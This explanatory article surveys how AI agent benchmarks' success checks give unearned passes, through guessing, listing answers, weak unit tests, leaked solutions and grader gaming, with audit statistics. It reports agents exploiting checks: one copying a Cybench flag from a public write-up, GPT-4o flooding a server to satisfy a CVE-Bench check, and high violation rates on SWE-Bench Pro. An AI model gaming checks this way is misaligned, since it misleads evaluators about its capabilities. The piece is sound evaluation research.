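# When automated success checks give credit for capabilities an agent does not have

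## Automated success checks and what a pass is taken to show

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, issuing commands and using the results to choose what to do next. Companies, government institutes and outside researchers measure what agents can do by counting how many tasks they complete in a collection called a benchmark. A benchmark can include hundreds of tasks with several attempts at each, so people seldom read the attempts individually. Instead, a program called a success check (also grader, verifier or oracle) decides which attempts succeeded, usually by looking only at the result. An attempt that it credits is a pass, regardless of how the agent reached the result.

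An agent can pass a success check without using the skill the task is meant to test. Cybench is a benchmark of hacking challenges from past human competitions. In one of them, back_to_the_past, a website has left its version-control folder open to the public. The intended attack is to download the folder, search the history of changes, restore an earlier version of the site and read the secret string in a file there. An agent that does this and submits the string scores 1. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 1, but without attacking the website. The agent could not reach the site because its address did not resolve, and it found no challenge service on the local network. It then found the string in the competition organisers' write-up of the solution, in their public GitHub repository. The run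 passed because the success check only compares the submitted string with the correct one.

### Agents, traces and four kinds of check

A model on its own only produces text. Software around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes its commands to tools and returns the results, so a score belongs to the model and the harness together. The task environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a folder of code, a copy of a shopping site or a network with a vulnerable server. The trace is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, their results and any visible reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may write at the end of its trace that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

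Most success checks belong to one of four types. One of these, answer matching, compares the agent's final text with a stored answer. The check may require an identical string, accept any response that contains the stored answer, or tolerate small differences in wording. Answer matching is by far the most common method in language-model testing as a whole. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else.

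Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and check whether it does what it should. In SWE-bench Verified, probably the best-known coding benchmark for agents, the agent gets a bug report from an open-source Python project and can edit the code. The agent passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

An end-state check inspects the state of a database, website, machine or simulator after the agent has finished. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the site's backend for an order rather than relying on the confirmation page. OSWorld gives the agent a whole operating system, then runs scripts to check the files, application settings and database contents.

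Flag capture comes from security training. The people who build the exercise plant a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack should expose it. The check is another form of answer matching, but the string stands for more because they take its recovery as proof of the attack. *AgentLSD* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to its objective success condition and to challenges that evaluators can repeat unchanged for many agents. It also notes the obvious weakness that flags are artificial and the challenges are puzzles rather than production systems.

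### From a pass to a capability

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that must hold before a pass shows that an agent has a capability. Outcome validity holds when the check's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent completed the task. A patch that passes a thin set of tests but leaves the bug in place violates this condition. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets. The Cybench run fails here because the agent submitted the correct flag, which a person checking by hand would also have accepted, but found it through a web search without any hacking.

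Outcome-validity and task-validity flaws need different repairs. Stricter string comparison would not have solved the problem with the write-up, just as cutting off internet access does not fix thin tests. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found outcome-validity flaws in seven and task-validity flaws in seven. Either kind of flaw can also make a capable agent fail, for instance when a tool is broken or the check rejects a correct answer because of unexpected wording.

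(A further question is whether the task stands for anything larger. Psychologists call this construct validity, and Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered evidence for it. An agent that earns every flag honestly may still do badly against a real company's network, and no repair to the success check would reveal that.)

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass unearned when it does not show that the agent has the intended capability. An agent can get an unearned pass in five main ways.

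The simplest way for an agent to pass a check without the capability is by luck. A random guess passes a four-option question a quarter of the time but almost never matches a long random string. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its own old evaluation logs and found that every model in its flag-guessing analysis had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and that none had succeeded.

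*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the label "Lucky Pass" to 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. In these runs, the agent reached a working patch but retried blindly, broke things it had already fixed or skipped verification. The label describes how the agent worked, not whether the patch was correct. An agent that fixes a bug by messy trial and error has still fixed it, so a Lucky Pass is unearned only if the tests accepted a wrong or incomplete patch.

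An agent with poor odds of guessing the answer in one try can get good odds by enumerating the candidates. It can list them all in one response if the check accepts any response containing the stored answer, or submit them one by one if the check allows repeated submissions.

A weak check accepts wrong work, as when an agent writes a fix in good faith but misses an edge case that the tests don't cover either.

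A leaked answer is solution material that the agent can reach during the run, such as a write-up on the web or a newer release of the library that already contains the fix. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where the evaluators had accidentally left it. This differs from the more familiar worry that a model saw the benchmark in training, and using a benchmark newer than the model does not prevent leaked answers.

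There is experimental evidence that agents do use what leaks, at least for small models. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters the same 135 encyclopedia questions under matched conditions. In one condition a source contained a sentence with the correct answer. In another the same sentence carried a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. Success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct sentence, so the scores were following the planted value and not just responding to an extra source. (The gap combines the help from the right answer with the harm from the wrong one, and the design cannot separate them.)

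The remaining way is grader gaming, where the agent exploits a gap in the check to pass without doing the task. CAISI's clearest case comes from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must exploit known software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o had to craft a request that would use a particular vulnerability to send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it streamed endless random data at the server until the server stopped responding, which was the condition the check tested for.

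Luck and weak checks can give an agent undeserved credit without any intent on its part. A leaked answer may or may not involve intent, since an agent may search for the official fix or come across it while reading the project's history. Enumeration is a deliberate strategy but often an innocent one, and a person taking the same test might do it too. Grader gaming comes closest to requiring intent, because the agent usually has to aim at whatever the check measures, but even there GPT-4o may have understood its job as taking the server down.

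Evaluators disagree about whether their definitions of cheating should include the model's intent. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that subverts the measurement. CAISI's companion page, NIST's *Background*, states that the evaluator's intent matters to the validity of a measurement and the model's does not. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions that fall outside the scope of the task or break its rules, without necessarily implying deception. Luo and colleagues are stricter, reserving the word "violation" for unearned passes where the trace shows a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice to use it and a bearing on the grade. Published rates of "cheating", "violations" and "unearned passes"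 therefore count different things and are not directly comparable. CAISI's position seems right for measuring how capable an agent is, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with real work has good reason to care about the agent's intent as well.

### The arithmetic of false credit

How badly unearned passes distort a score depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Let $p$ be the true solve rate, the share of runs that solve the task as intended. Let $f$ be the false-credit rate, the chance that the check credits a run that did not. Let $m$ be the wrongful-rejection rate, the chance that the check fails a run that did. The observed pass rate is then

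$$P = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

and the unearned share of passes is $(1-p)f/P$.

Suppose $f = 0.05$ and $m = 0$, so the check wrongly credits one in twenty unsuccessful runs and never rejects good work. This value of $f$ is plausible, since Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of all logs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench showed a success due to cheating. Only runs without a proper solution can earn false credit, so $f$ was at least 0.048 on that benchmark.

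| True solve rate $p$ | Observed pass rate $P$ | Unearned share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.810 | 1% |

The check wrongly passes the same share of failed runs in every row. On tasks the agent mostly solves, there are few failed runs to miscredit, so the flaw is easy to miss. On tasks it solves one time in ten, nearly a third of the passes come from failed runs, and below a true solve rate of about 4.8%, most of them do. The check also understates improvement. When an agent's true solve rate rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, its score rises from about 6% to 14.5%, a factor of 2.4. These errors are a problem because evaluators look for the first signs of a new capability on hard tasks at the edge of what agents can do.

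Wrongful rejections can offset wrongful passes, so a plausible overall pass rate does not guarantee that individual passes are earned. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on half of its attempts ($p = 0.5$), and the check wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes. The observed pass rate is then exactly 0.5, which is correct, but one pass in twenty is unearned.

The same equation arises when people measure rare events in other fields. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if one in a thousand online items breaks the rules, and a labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items, about half of the labeller's detections are false. *SALUS* (2026) applies the equation to faulty questions in database benchmarks and inverts it to estimate the true rate from the observed one.

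The quantity $p$ counts runs, so it does not directly measure what an agent can do. If an agent copies a published solution, the formula counts that run as unsolved, even though the agent might have been able to find its own. An unearned pass therefore leaves the capability undemonstrated without showing that the agent lacks it.

The larger simplification is treating $f$ as a single number. In real checks it varies, partly from task to task. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises. They then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the solutions that passed the original ones. Weaker models' passes were false more often. The formula predicts this even with a constant $f$, because weaker models have a lower $p$. But the effect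 came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so false credit was concentrated there. If the poorly tested problems are also the ones an agent cannot solve, an average of $f$ over the whole benchmark will understate how much false credit the agent gets.

Retries raise $f$ as well. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each unsuccessful attempt has an independent 5% chance of false credit, ten of them have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. (Independence is generous in some cases and harsh in others: a weak test may accept the same wrong answer every time, or never.)

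The false-credit rate $f$ also depends on the agent. Audits of passes do not measure $f$ directly, because the unearned share depends on both $f$ and $p$. Milner and colleagues find that the share of unsupported flags runs from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on another, but some of that spread may just reflect difficulty. Comparing models on the same tasks gives better evidence. On 49 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 24% with Claude Opus 4.7 and on 73% with its successor, Claude Fable 5. If $f$ were constant, a stronger model should have shown a smaller unearned share. The next release, Fable 5.1, fell back to 11% on a slightly smaller set. It also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of those 13, Fable 5's pass had involved a violation. Luo and colleagues did not equalise network access or other settings between the models,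 so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but it is hard to see how a fixed false-credit rate could produce this pattern.

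## Credit for guessing, listing answers or doing nothing

Answer matching and end-state checks can both credit an agent that lacks the relevant skill. An agent may pass a text comparison by listing guesses, or a comparison of database states by doing nothing.

### How a text comparison reaches its verdict

An exact-match check, which requires an identical string, accepts few wrong answers but rejects many right ones. If the stored answer is "10", the check marks both "10." and "ten" wrong.

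A normalised match converts both strings to a common form before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, removes accents, ignores capitals, collapses spaces, and strips formatting marks and any punctuation at the start or end. A separate function can parse numbers written as "thirteen" or "57.7 million", and requires exact equality unless the task sets a tolerance.

A substring match, which looks for the stored answer anywhere in the response, suits agents that answer in full sentences, but a plain search also finds "10" inside "100". *TimeWarp* therefore accepts a match only at word boundaries. With "10" as the stored answer, the methods give these verdicts:

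| Response | Exact | Normalised | Substring | Substring at word boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 10. | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The total is 10 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The total is 100 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| The total is not 10 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Requiring word boundaries stops "100" from matching "10", but the check still passes a response that denies the answer is 10 or lists 10 among five numbers. Zhu and colleagues treat negation and listing as separate hazards, and found that neither WebArena nor tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, guards against either. A designer can add strings that a correct response must not contain, as *TimeWarp* allows, but this stops a list only if the designer guessed which wrong answers would be on it.

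*Surfer 2* (2025), an agent developer's technical report, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use substring matching and 45 that use exact matching.

### The arithmetic of listing and retrying

If a question has $N$ equally likely answers, an agent that makes $g$ distinct guesses succeeds with probability $g/N$. With 50 possible answers, one guess succeeds 2% of the time, but if the check is a substring match, the agent can pass every time by listing all 50 in one response.

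Listing every possible answer is therefore practical only when $N$ is small. A yes-or-no question has $N = 2$, so "yes or no" is a complete list. A string of six random lower-case letters has about 309 million possibilities, and a complete list would be billions of characters long. Real answers are seldom equally likely, though, and an agent that knows something about the subject can list the plausible ones first. An agent that narrows 50 candidates to five, including the correct one, shows some knowledge, but a substring match would give it the same credit as an agent that knew the answer.

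Retries work in a similar way. A check with false-credit rate $f$ rejects all of $k$ independent unsolved runs with probability $(1-f)^k$, so the chance of at least one unearned pass is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

For $f = 0.02$ and $k = 50$ this comes to about 64%. An agent that makes one random guess among 50 answers has an $f$ of 0.02, so this is the earlier example with the guesses spread over 50 runs. The chance is below 100% because an agent that starts afresh each time will repeat some of its guesses. Unlimited submissions within one run are worse than the same number of retries, because an agent that remembers what it has tried can avoid repeats and is certain to pass within 50 submissions.

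These odds directly affect best-of-k scores such as pass@k. If an agent can do none of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and $f = 0.02$ for every task, its average score stays at about 2 however many runs there are, but its best-of-50 score is about 64.

Results from a small coding agent show how quickly a few passes spread over many tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made 664 runs on those 83 tasks and passed 10 times. The passes covered 7 tasks, so a success rate of 1.5% per run became 8.4% of tasks solved at least once. (Independent runs with equal odds would have given about 11%. The real figure is lower because some passes fell on the same task.)

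These passes may all be genuine, but *Contain, Conform, Compare* does not attribute them to the modifications, because the baseline might have solved the same tasks with more attempts. An agent that solves a task once in ten runs has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. A rare skill and a rare error in the check also look the same in a best-of-k score.

If a grader is inconsistent, an agent could resubmit the same borderline answer until it passes. *Veritas* (2026) reports this inconsistency in the official check of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark where a language model grades the answers. On 72 of 500 tasks, the grader's verdict changed on identical input.

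Some robot simulators in effect allow almost unlimited submissions. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where agents control simulated robots, the evaluator applies the success test at every simulation step and keeps the first success even if the robot later undoes it. Each step therefore acts as another submission. However, the scene barely changes between steps, so they are far from independent, and using the number of steps as $k$ in the formula would exaggerate the risk.

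### Tasks whose right outcome is no change

tau-bench puts the agent in the role of a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent must follow the company's policy while looking up and editing records. Afterwards the check compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. On some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's replies.

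The agent should refuse some of the requests. For example, a customer may ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees the fare conditions and declines, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that exits immediately also leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text, so the check passes both.

Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, which are the shares of tasks in each set that the benchmark's designers made impossible on purpose. A working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. (Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a set of conference slides, gives the 35% to a different model, o3-mini-high. The do-nothing agent is ahead in either case.)

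Doing nothing scores well because an agent can lose credit on these tasks only by taking a wrong action. A working agent might misread the policy, give in to the customer or edit the wrong record. The do-nothing agent makes none of these mistakes, so it gets full marks on every such task and zero on the rest. Repeating the test does not expose the do-nothing agent. To account for luck, evaluators sometimes report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. A working agent's score usually falls as $k$ grows, but the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% because it passes the same tasks every time.

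Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database, which scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. These scores are 2 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the agent that does nothing. The increases match the share of tasks in each set where the stored answer is text from the database and is checked by substring match. On tau-bench, listing every answer was a much smaller problem than doing nothing.

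Subtracting 38 points from every model's airline score would be wrong, because a model that looks up the ticket and refuses for the right reason has earned its pass. The score doesn't show how many of a model's passes were earned this way and how many came from runs where the model gave up, crashed or misunderstood the request before it accessed the database. The do-nothing agent, a program written to test the benchmark, shows how much credit is available for inaction, not how much any real model received.

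### Trivial outputs on web and workplace benchmarks

WebArena has a similar weakness. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes its original checks as looking at the content of the agent's answer, the resulting state of the website or the final address in the browser. For impossible tasks, the stored answer is "N/A" and a language model grades the agent's reply. Zhu and colleagues found that this grader accepts an empty reply. They estimate that this flaw and substring matches that ignore irrelevant extra text together inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

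In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search ten popular benchmarks for flaws and write programs that would score as high as possible without doing the tasks. The programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including WebArena and OSWorld. But most of these results had little to do with guessing. The WebArena program exploited weak string matching and also used stored answers that an agent could reach during the run. Across all ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues rated weak string matching among the less severe kinds of flaw, because how much an agent can exploit it depends heavily on the task.

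Checks on professional work can be unreliable. *Veritas* covers 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and confirms, by running the checks, that the checks for 27 of them accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. One check passes a medical-style survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times. Another scores a list of genes whose activity differs between two conditions. It calculates precision, normally the share of reported genes that are correct, over the true genes only, so wrong entries do not lower it. As in the substring problem, an agent could name every gene in the dataset without losing any precision.

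Other benchmarks have faults in their simulated tools. MedAgentBench tests agents on a mock system of electronic health records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that when an agent sends a request to change a record, the software replies that it has executed the request but changes nothing. The check grades only the content of the request. The benchmark's designers did this deliberately and documented it in their paper, though not in anything the agent reads. This seems a fairly mild case, since writing the right request is most of the skill, but a pass doesn't show that the request would have worked on a real system.

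Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a worse fault in tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench that includes telephone customers. One tool adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the code that should enforce this is switched off. In their test, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. They then constructed 1,120 sequences of actions in which an agent tops up a suspended line. The evaluator passed every sequence, but failed the same sequences after they repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers this fault, so it may never have affected a published score.

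Auditors found all of these flaws by inspecting code or by building inputs to expose a fault. There is less evidence that real agents benefited from them. Zhu and colleagues give one example from WebArena, where the task was to find the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. The agent tried to do the task and did not game the check. It answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the grading model marked it correct.

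*Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's string checks with a majority vote of five language-model judges to avoid false passes from substring matching. The paper does not report how many passes this removed. It also changed the check used to score its own agent, and model judges make mistakes too.

Human reviews could establish how often real passes are unearned, but two recent ones covered only failures. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, and Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for good runs that the checks had rejected, so their corrections can only raise scores.

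### False successes in robot simulators

The evidence from robotics is better because one audit used probes to search for flaws and also measured how often existing robot-control models benefited from them. These models, called policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. A hand-written check uses the positions of objects in the simulator to determine whether the robot followed the instruction. Benchmark designers often test the check on a scripted expert that performs the task properly. This shows that the check accepts a good performance but provides little evidence about whether it rejects a bad one.

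In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a four-step system called SimAudit to audit the checks for 142 tasks across the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

1. A language-model agent reads the instruction and writes down what must be true when the task is done. Separately, it reads the code and writes down what the check accepts.
2. It compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four situations in which the check should give the wrong verdict.
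3. It writes a short program to create each situation in the simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original check.
4. A separate vision-language model looks at images of the scene from several angles, together with the instruction and the verdict. It never sees the code, so the check's logic cannot influence its judgement.

One task asks the robot to place an object on a stand. The check tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot has sent the command to open its grippers, but it doesn't test the object's height. SimAudit had the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and send the open command. The check recorded a success on the next step of the simulation, while the mouse was still in the gripper.

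SimAudit proposed 568 situations, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183. The reviewing model discarded about two-thirds of these, often because the situation was physically impossible or the check's verdict was reasonable. Removing duplicates left 61 distinct defects across 49 tasks. Of these, 40 were false successes, which Song and colleagues call phantom successes, and 21 were wrongful rejections. Two human annotators independently confirmed all 61. They also examined 50 of the discarded candidates and found no real defects.

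The list of defects is therefore probably accurate but unlikely to be complete. With four proposals per task, SimAudit may have missed faults that nobody has looked for since.

The errors differ by benchmark. RoboCasa365 had 17 false successes and one wrongful rejection, mostly because its checks omit conditions or have tolerances that are too loose. One check counts a straw as being in a cup when it is only resting on the rim. RoboDojo had three false successes and nine wrongful rejections. RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 false successes and 11 wrongful rejections, many of them because the check reads the command sent to the gripper rather than what the fingers are doing.

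Three of the false successes come from judging the outcome too early. In a block-stacking task, the check records a success while three badly aligned blocks are still upright, and within 60 milliseconds the stack is falling. Some early verdicts are correct, though. Song and colleagues continued ten probes in which RoboTwin had recorded a success with the object still in the gripper, and in all ten the object ended up in the right place.

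To measure the effect on real policies, they repaired the checks and scored the same runs both ways. The repaired checks require success to last for one second. They still accepted all 1,233 of the scripted expert's runs used to test them, so the repairs did not make the tasks harder than intended. The policies kept running after the original check's first success, which gave them a chance to finish properly. The table shows the results on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The last column gives the false-credit rate $f$, which here is the number of reversed passes divided by the number of runs that the repaired check fails.

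| Policy | Original score | Repaired score | Share of passes reversed | False-credit rate $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 8% |

The weakest policy has the largest share of unearned passes, as one would expect when there are more failures to miscredit. But $f$ runs the other way. The check credits about a third of the failed runs of the two strongest policies, and only 8% of π0.5's. One plausible explanation is that strong policies mostly fail by a small margin, and a loose check is most likely to credit a near miss. (LingBot-VA's rate rests on only eight reversed passes, so it could easily be off by a lot.)

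The changed verdicts are also concentrated in 4 to 19 of the 50 tasks, depending on the policy, which the averages don't show. In the largest group, policies got credit for pressing an object without touching it, because the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. On the bell-clicking task, π0.5 loses all its successes, X-VLA drops from 95% to 20%, and LingBot-VA loses none. The original scores would have badly misled anyone deciding whether X-VLA can ring a bell, even though its overall score falls by only about three points and the ranking of the five policies stays the same.

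On the other two benchmarks, Song and colleagues re-scored only tasks with known defects, so the effect on the full benchmarks is probably smaller. On RoboCasa365, the repairs reversed between 5.1% and 12.5% of passes for four of the six policies and changed no verdicts for the other two. On RoboDojo, the repairs reversed no passes and raised every policy's score, in one case by 9.1 points.

The real policies received false credit, but there is no sign that they were trying to. They stopped above the bell or let go of an object too early, and the check happened to count that as success. The robot results therefore don't show how much credit an agent would get if it worked out what a check measures and aimed for that.

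## Unit tests that pass wrong fixes and copied ones

Coding agents also get credit for nearly correct fixes that fail in cases the tests don't cover. And they can get credit for a correct fix without working it out, by copying the one the project's developers wrote.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, has 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects. Each task goes back to a real change in which developers fixed a bug or added a feature. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the format, a task includes:

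- the repository as it stood before the change
- the issue, in which someone reported the problem or asked for the feature
- the reference patch (or gold patch), which is the developers' own change to the code
- the test patch, which contains the tests that they added or changed at the same time.

The agent sees only the repository and the issue. Its edits become a patch, which a program scores in four steps.

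1. It applies the agent's patch and the test patch to the old repository.
2. It runs the test files that the test patch changed.
3. A parser reads the log and works out which tests succeeded.
4. The agent passes if every test on two lists succeeded. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code, check that the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests, which already succeeded, check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

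Several later benchmarks score patches the same way. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that 93 software developers screened for OpenAI, mainly to remove vague issues and tests so specific that they reject good fixes. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, often with larger changes.

### A wrong patch that passes

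Suppose a calendar library has a function that returns the number of days in February, and it always returns 28. A user files an issue saying that leap years should have 29. The developers implement the full rule, under which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. They add a test for 2024, and the library already has one for 2023. An agent reads the issue and writes this:

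```python
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

| Year | Old code | Agent's patch | Reference patch | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 29 | 29 | fail-to-pass |
| 2023 | 28 | 28 | 28 | pass-to-pass |
| 2000 | 28 | 29 | 29 | none |
| 2100 | 28 | 29 | 28 | none |

The patch passes both tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100, which the old code got right. The pass-to-pass list didn't catch this regression because no test covers a century year like 2100.

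One test was enough for the developers, who knew the rule and only had to confirm that their own code ran as they intended. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, trace the problem to developers writing tests to check one particular patch, when a benchmark needs tests that separate correct patches from all the plausible wrong ones.

Real test suites have similar gaps. To resolve one issue in the plotting library seaborn, a patch must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removes values from both inputs at once, so a patch that crashes when only one input has a missing value still passes. In a SWE-Bench Pro task that adds a cache, the tests cover only the error handling. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a cache that stores nothing would pass.

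### How many passing patches are wrong

Researchers have measured this by reading patches, adding tests and comparing each patch's behaviour with the reference patch's. The early studies cover agents that are now far out of date, but they established these methods.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4, which was then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests, because the patch was incorrect, incomplete or in a different place from the developers' fix. For another 82 (33%), the issue or the comments on it already contained the solution. That left 91 good passes, or 4.0% of all tasks, compared with a published score of 12.5%.

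Weak tests account for less than half of that drop. Of the 286 passes in the published score, 35 were excluded before the review because the logs didn't show that every test had succeeded. Removing just the 78 patches from the other 251 would lower the score from 10.9% to 7.5%. Nine of the 78 may be correct, since they were counted as suspicious for changing different files or functions from the reference, and developers can often fix a bug in more than one place. Still, the problem remains in SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened subset, where Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the agent's 112 passes (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

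Reading patches is slow and has to be repeated for each new agent. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, which anyone can reuse. They ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault. In the calendar example, a new test for the year 2100 would expose the difference between the patches.

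UTBoost found missing tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 passes (15.7%) in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite. These percentages cover only the tasks where UTBoost found missing tests, so the share of all passes is much lower.

They also found that the parser sometimes mistook a comment in the log for a test name. Fixing this changed the test lists for more than half of the tasks and exposed more wrong passes. Together, the new tests and the new parser overturned 345 passes and changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on SWE-bench Lite and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified. Scores changed little. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified went from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%, with the leader losing 7 of its 275 passes.

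Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of the developers' tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the test patch changed. In this full run, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that prompts a small language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times under each patch to filter out unstable tests. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%). One of these was for a bug in the algebra library SymPy, where creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which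 stopped the false errors but also let imaginary coordinates through.

A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, though. If the calendar issue doesn't mention negative years, two good patches might treat them differently. The researchers sampled 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question.

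Applying the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 patches that PatchDiff had not flagged had failed the developers' tests, bringing the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so the interpretation of vague issues affects the estimate more than any sampling error does.

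The largest study is *SWE-ABS*, which covers 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. A language model writes tests for the code around the reference patch, then writes subtly wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then adds tests to catch those. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), compared with only 105 for UTBoost's tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank.

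| Study | Passes examined | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, one agent, full SWE-bench | people compare with the reference | 31% |
| UTBoost | 584, on 26 weakly tested Verified tasks | added tests, then human review | 15.7% |
| PatchDiff | 877, three agents, Verified | differences in behaviour, then human review of a sample | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041, 30 agents, Verified | tests aimed at plausible wrong patches | 19.8% |

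More aggressive tests find more errors, but they can also start to reject good work. When the SWE-ABS researchers read their new tests, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details peculiar to the reference patch. The 19.8% is the result after they corrected these tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether gives 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections are also open to argument. In one Django task, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone has set the password to a number. The issue, at least as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. (Tests that were too strict from the start are a separate problem, which OpenAI has audited SWE-Bench Pro for.)

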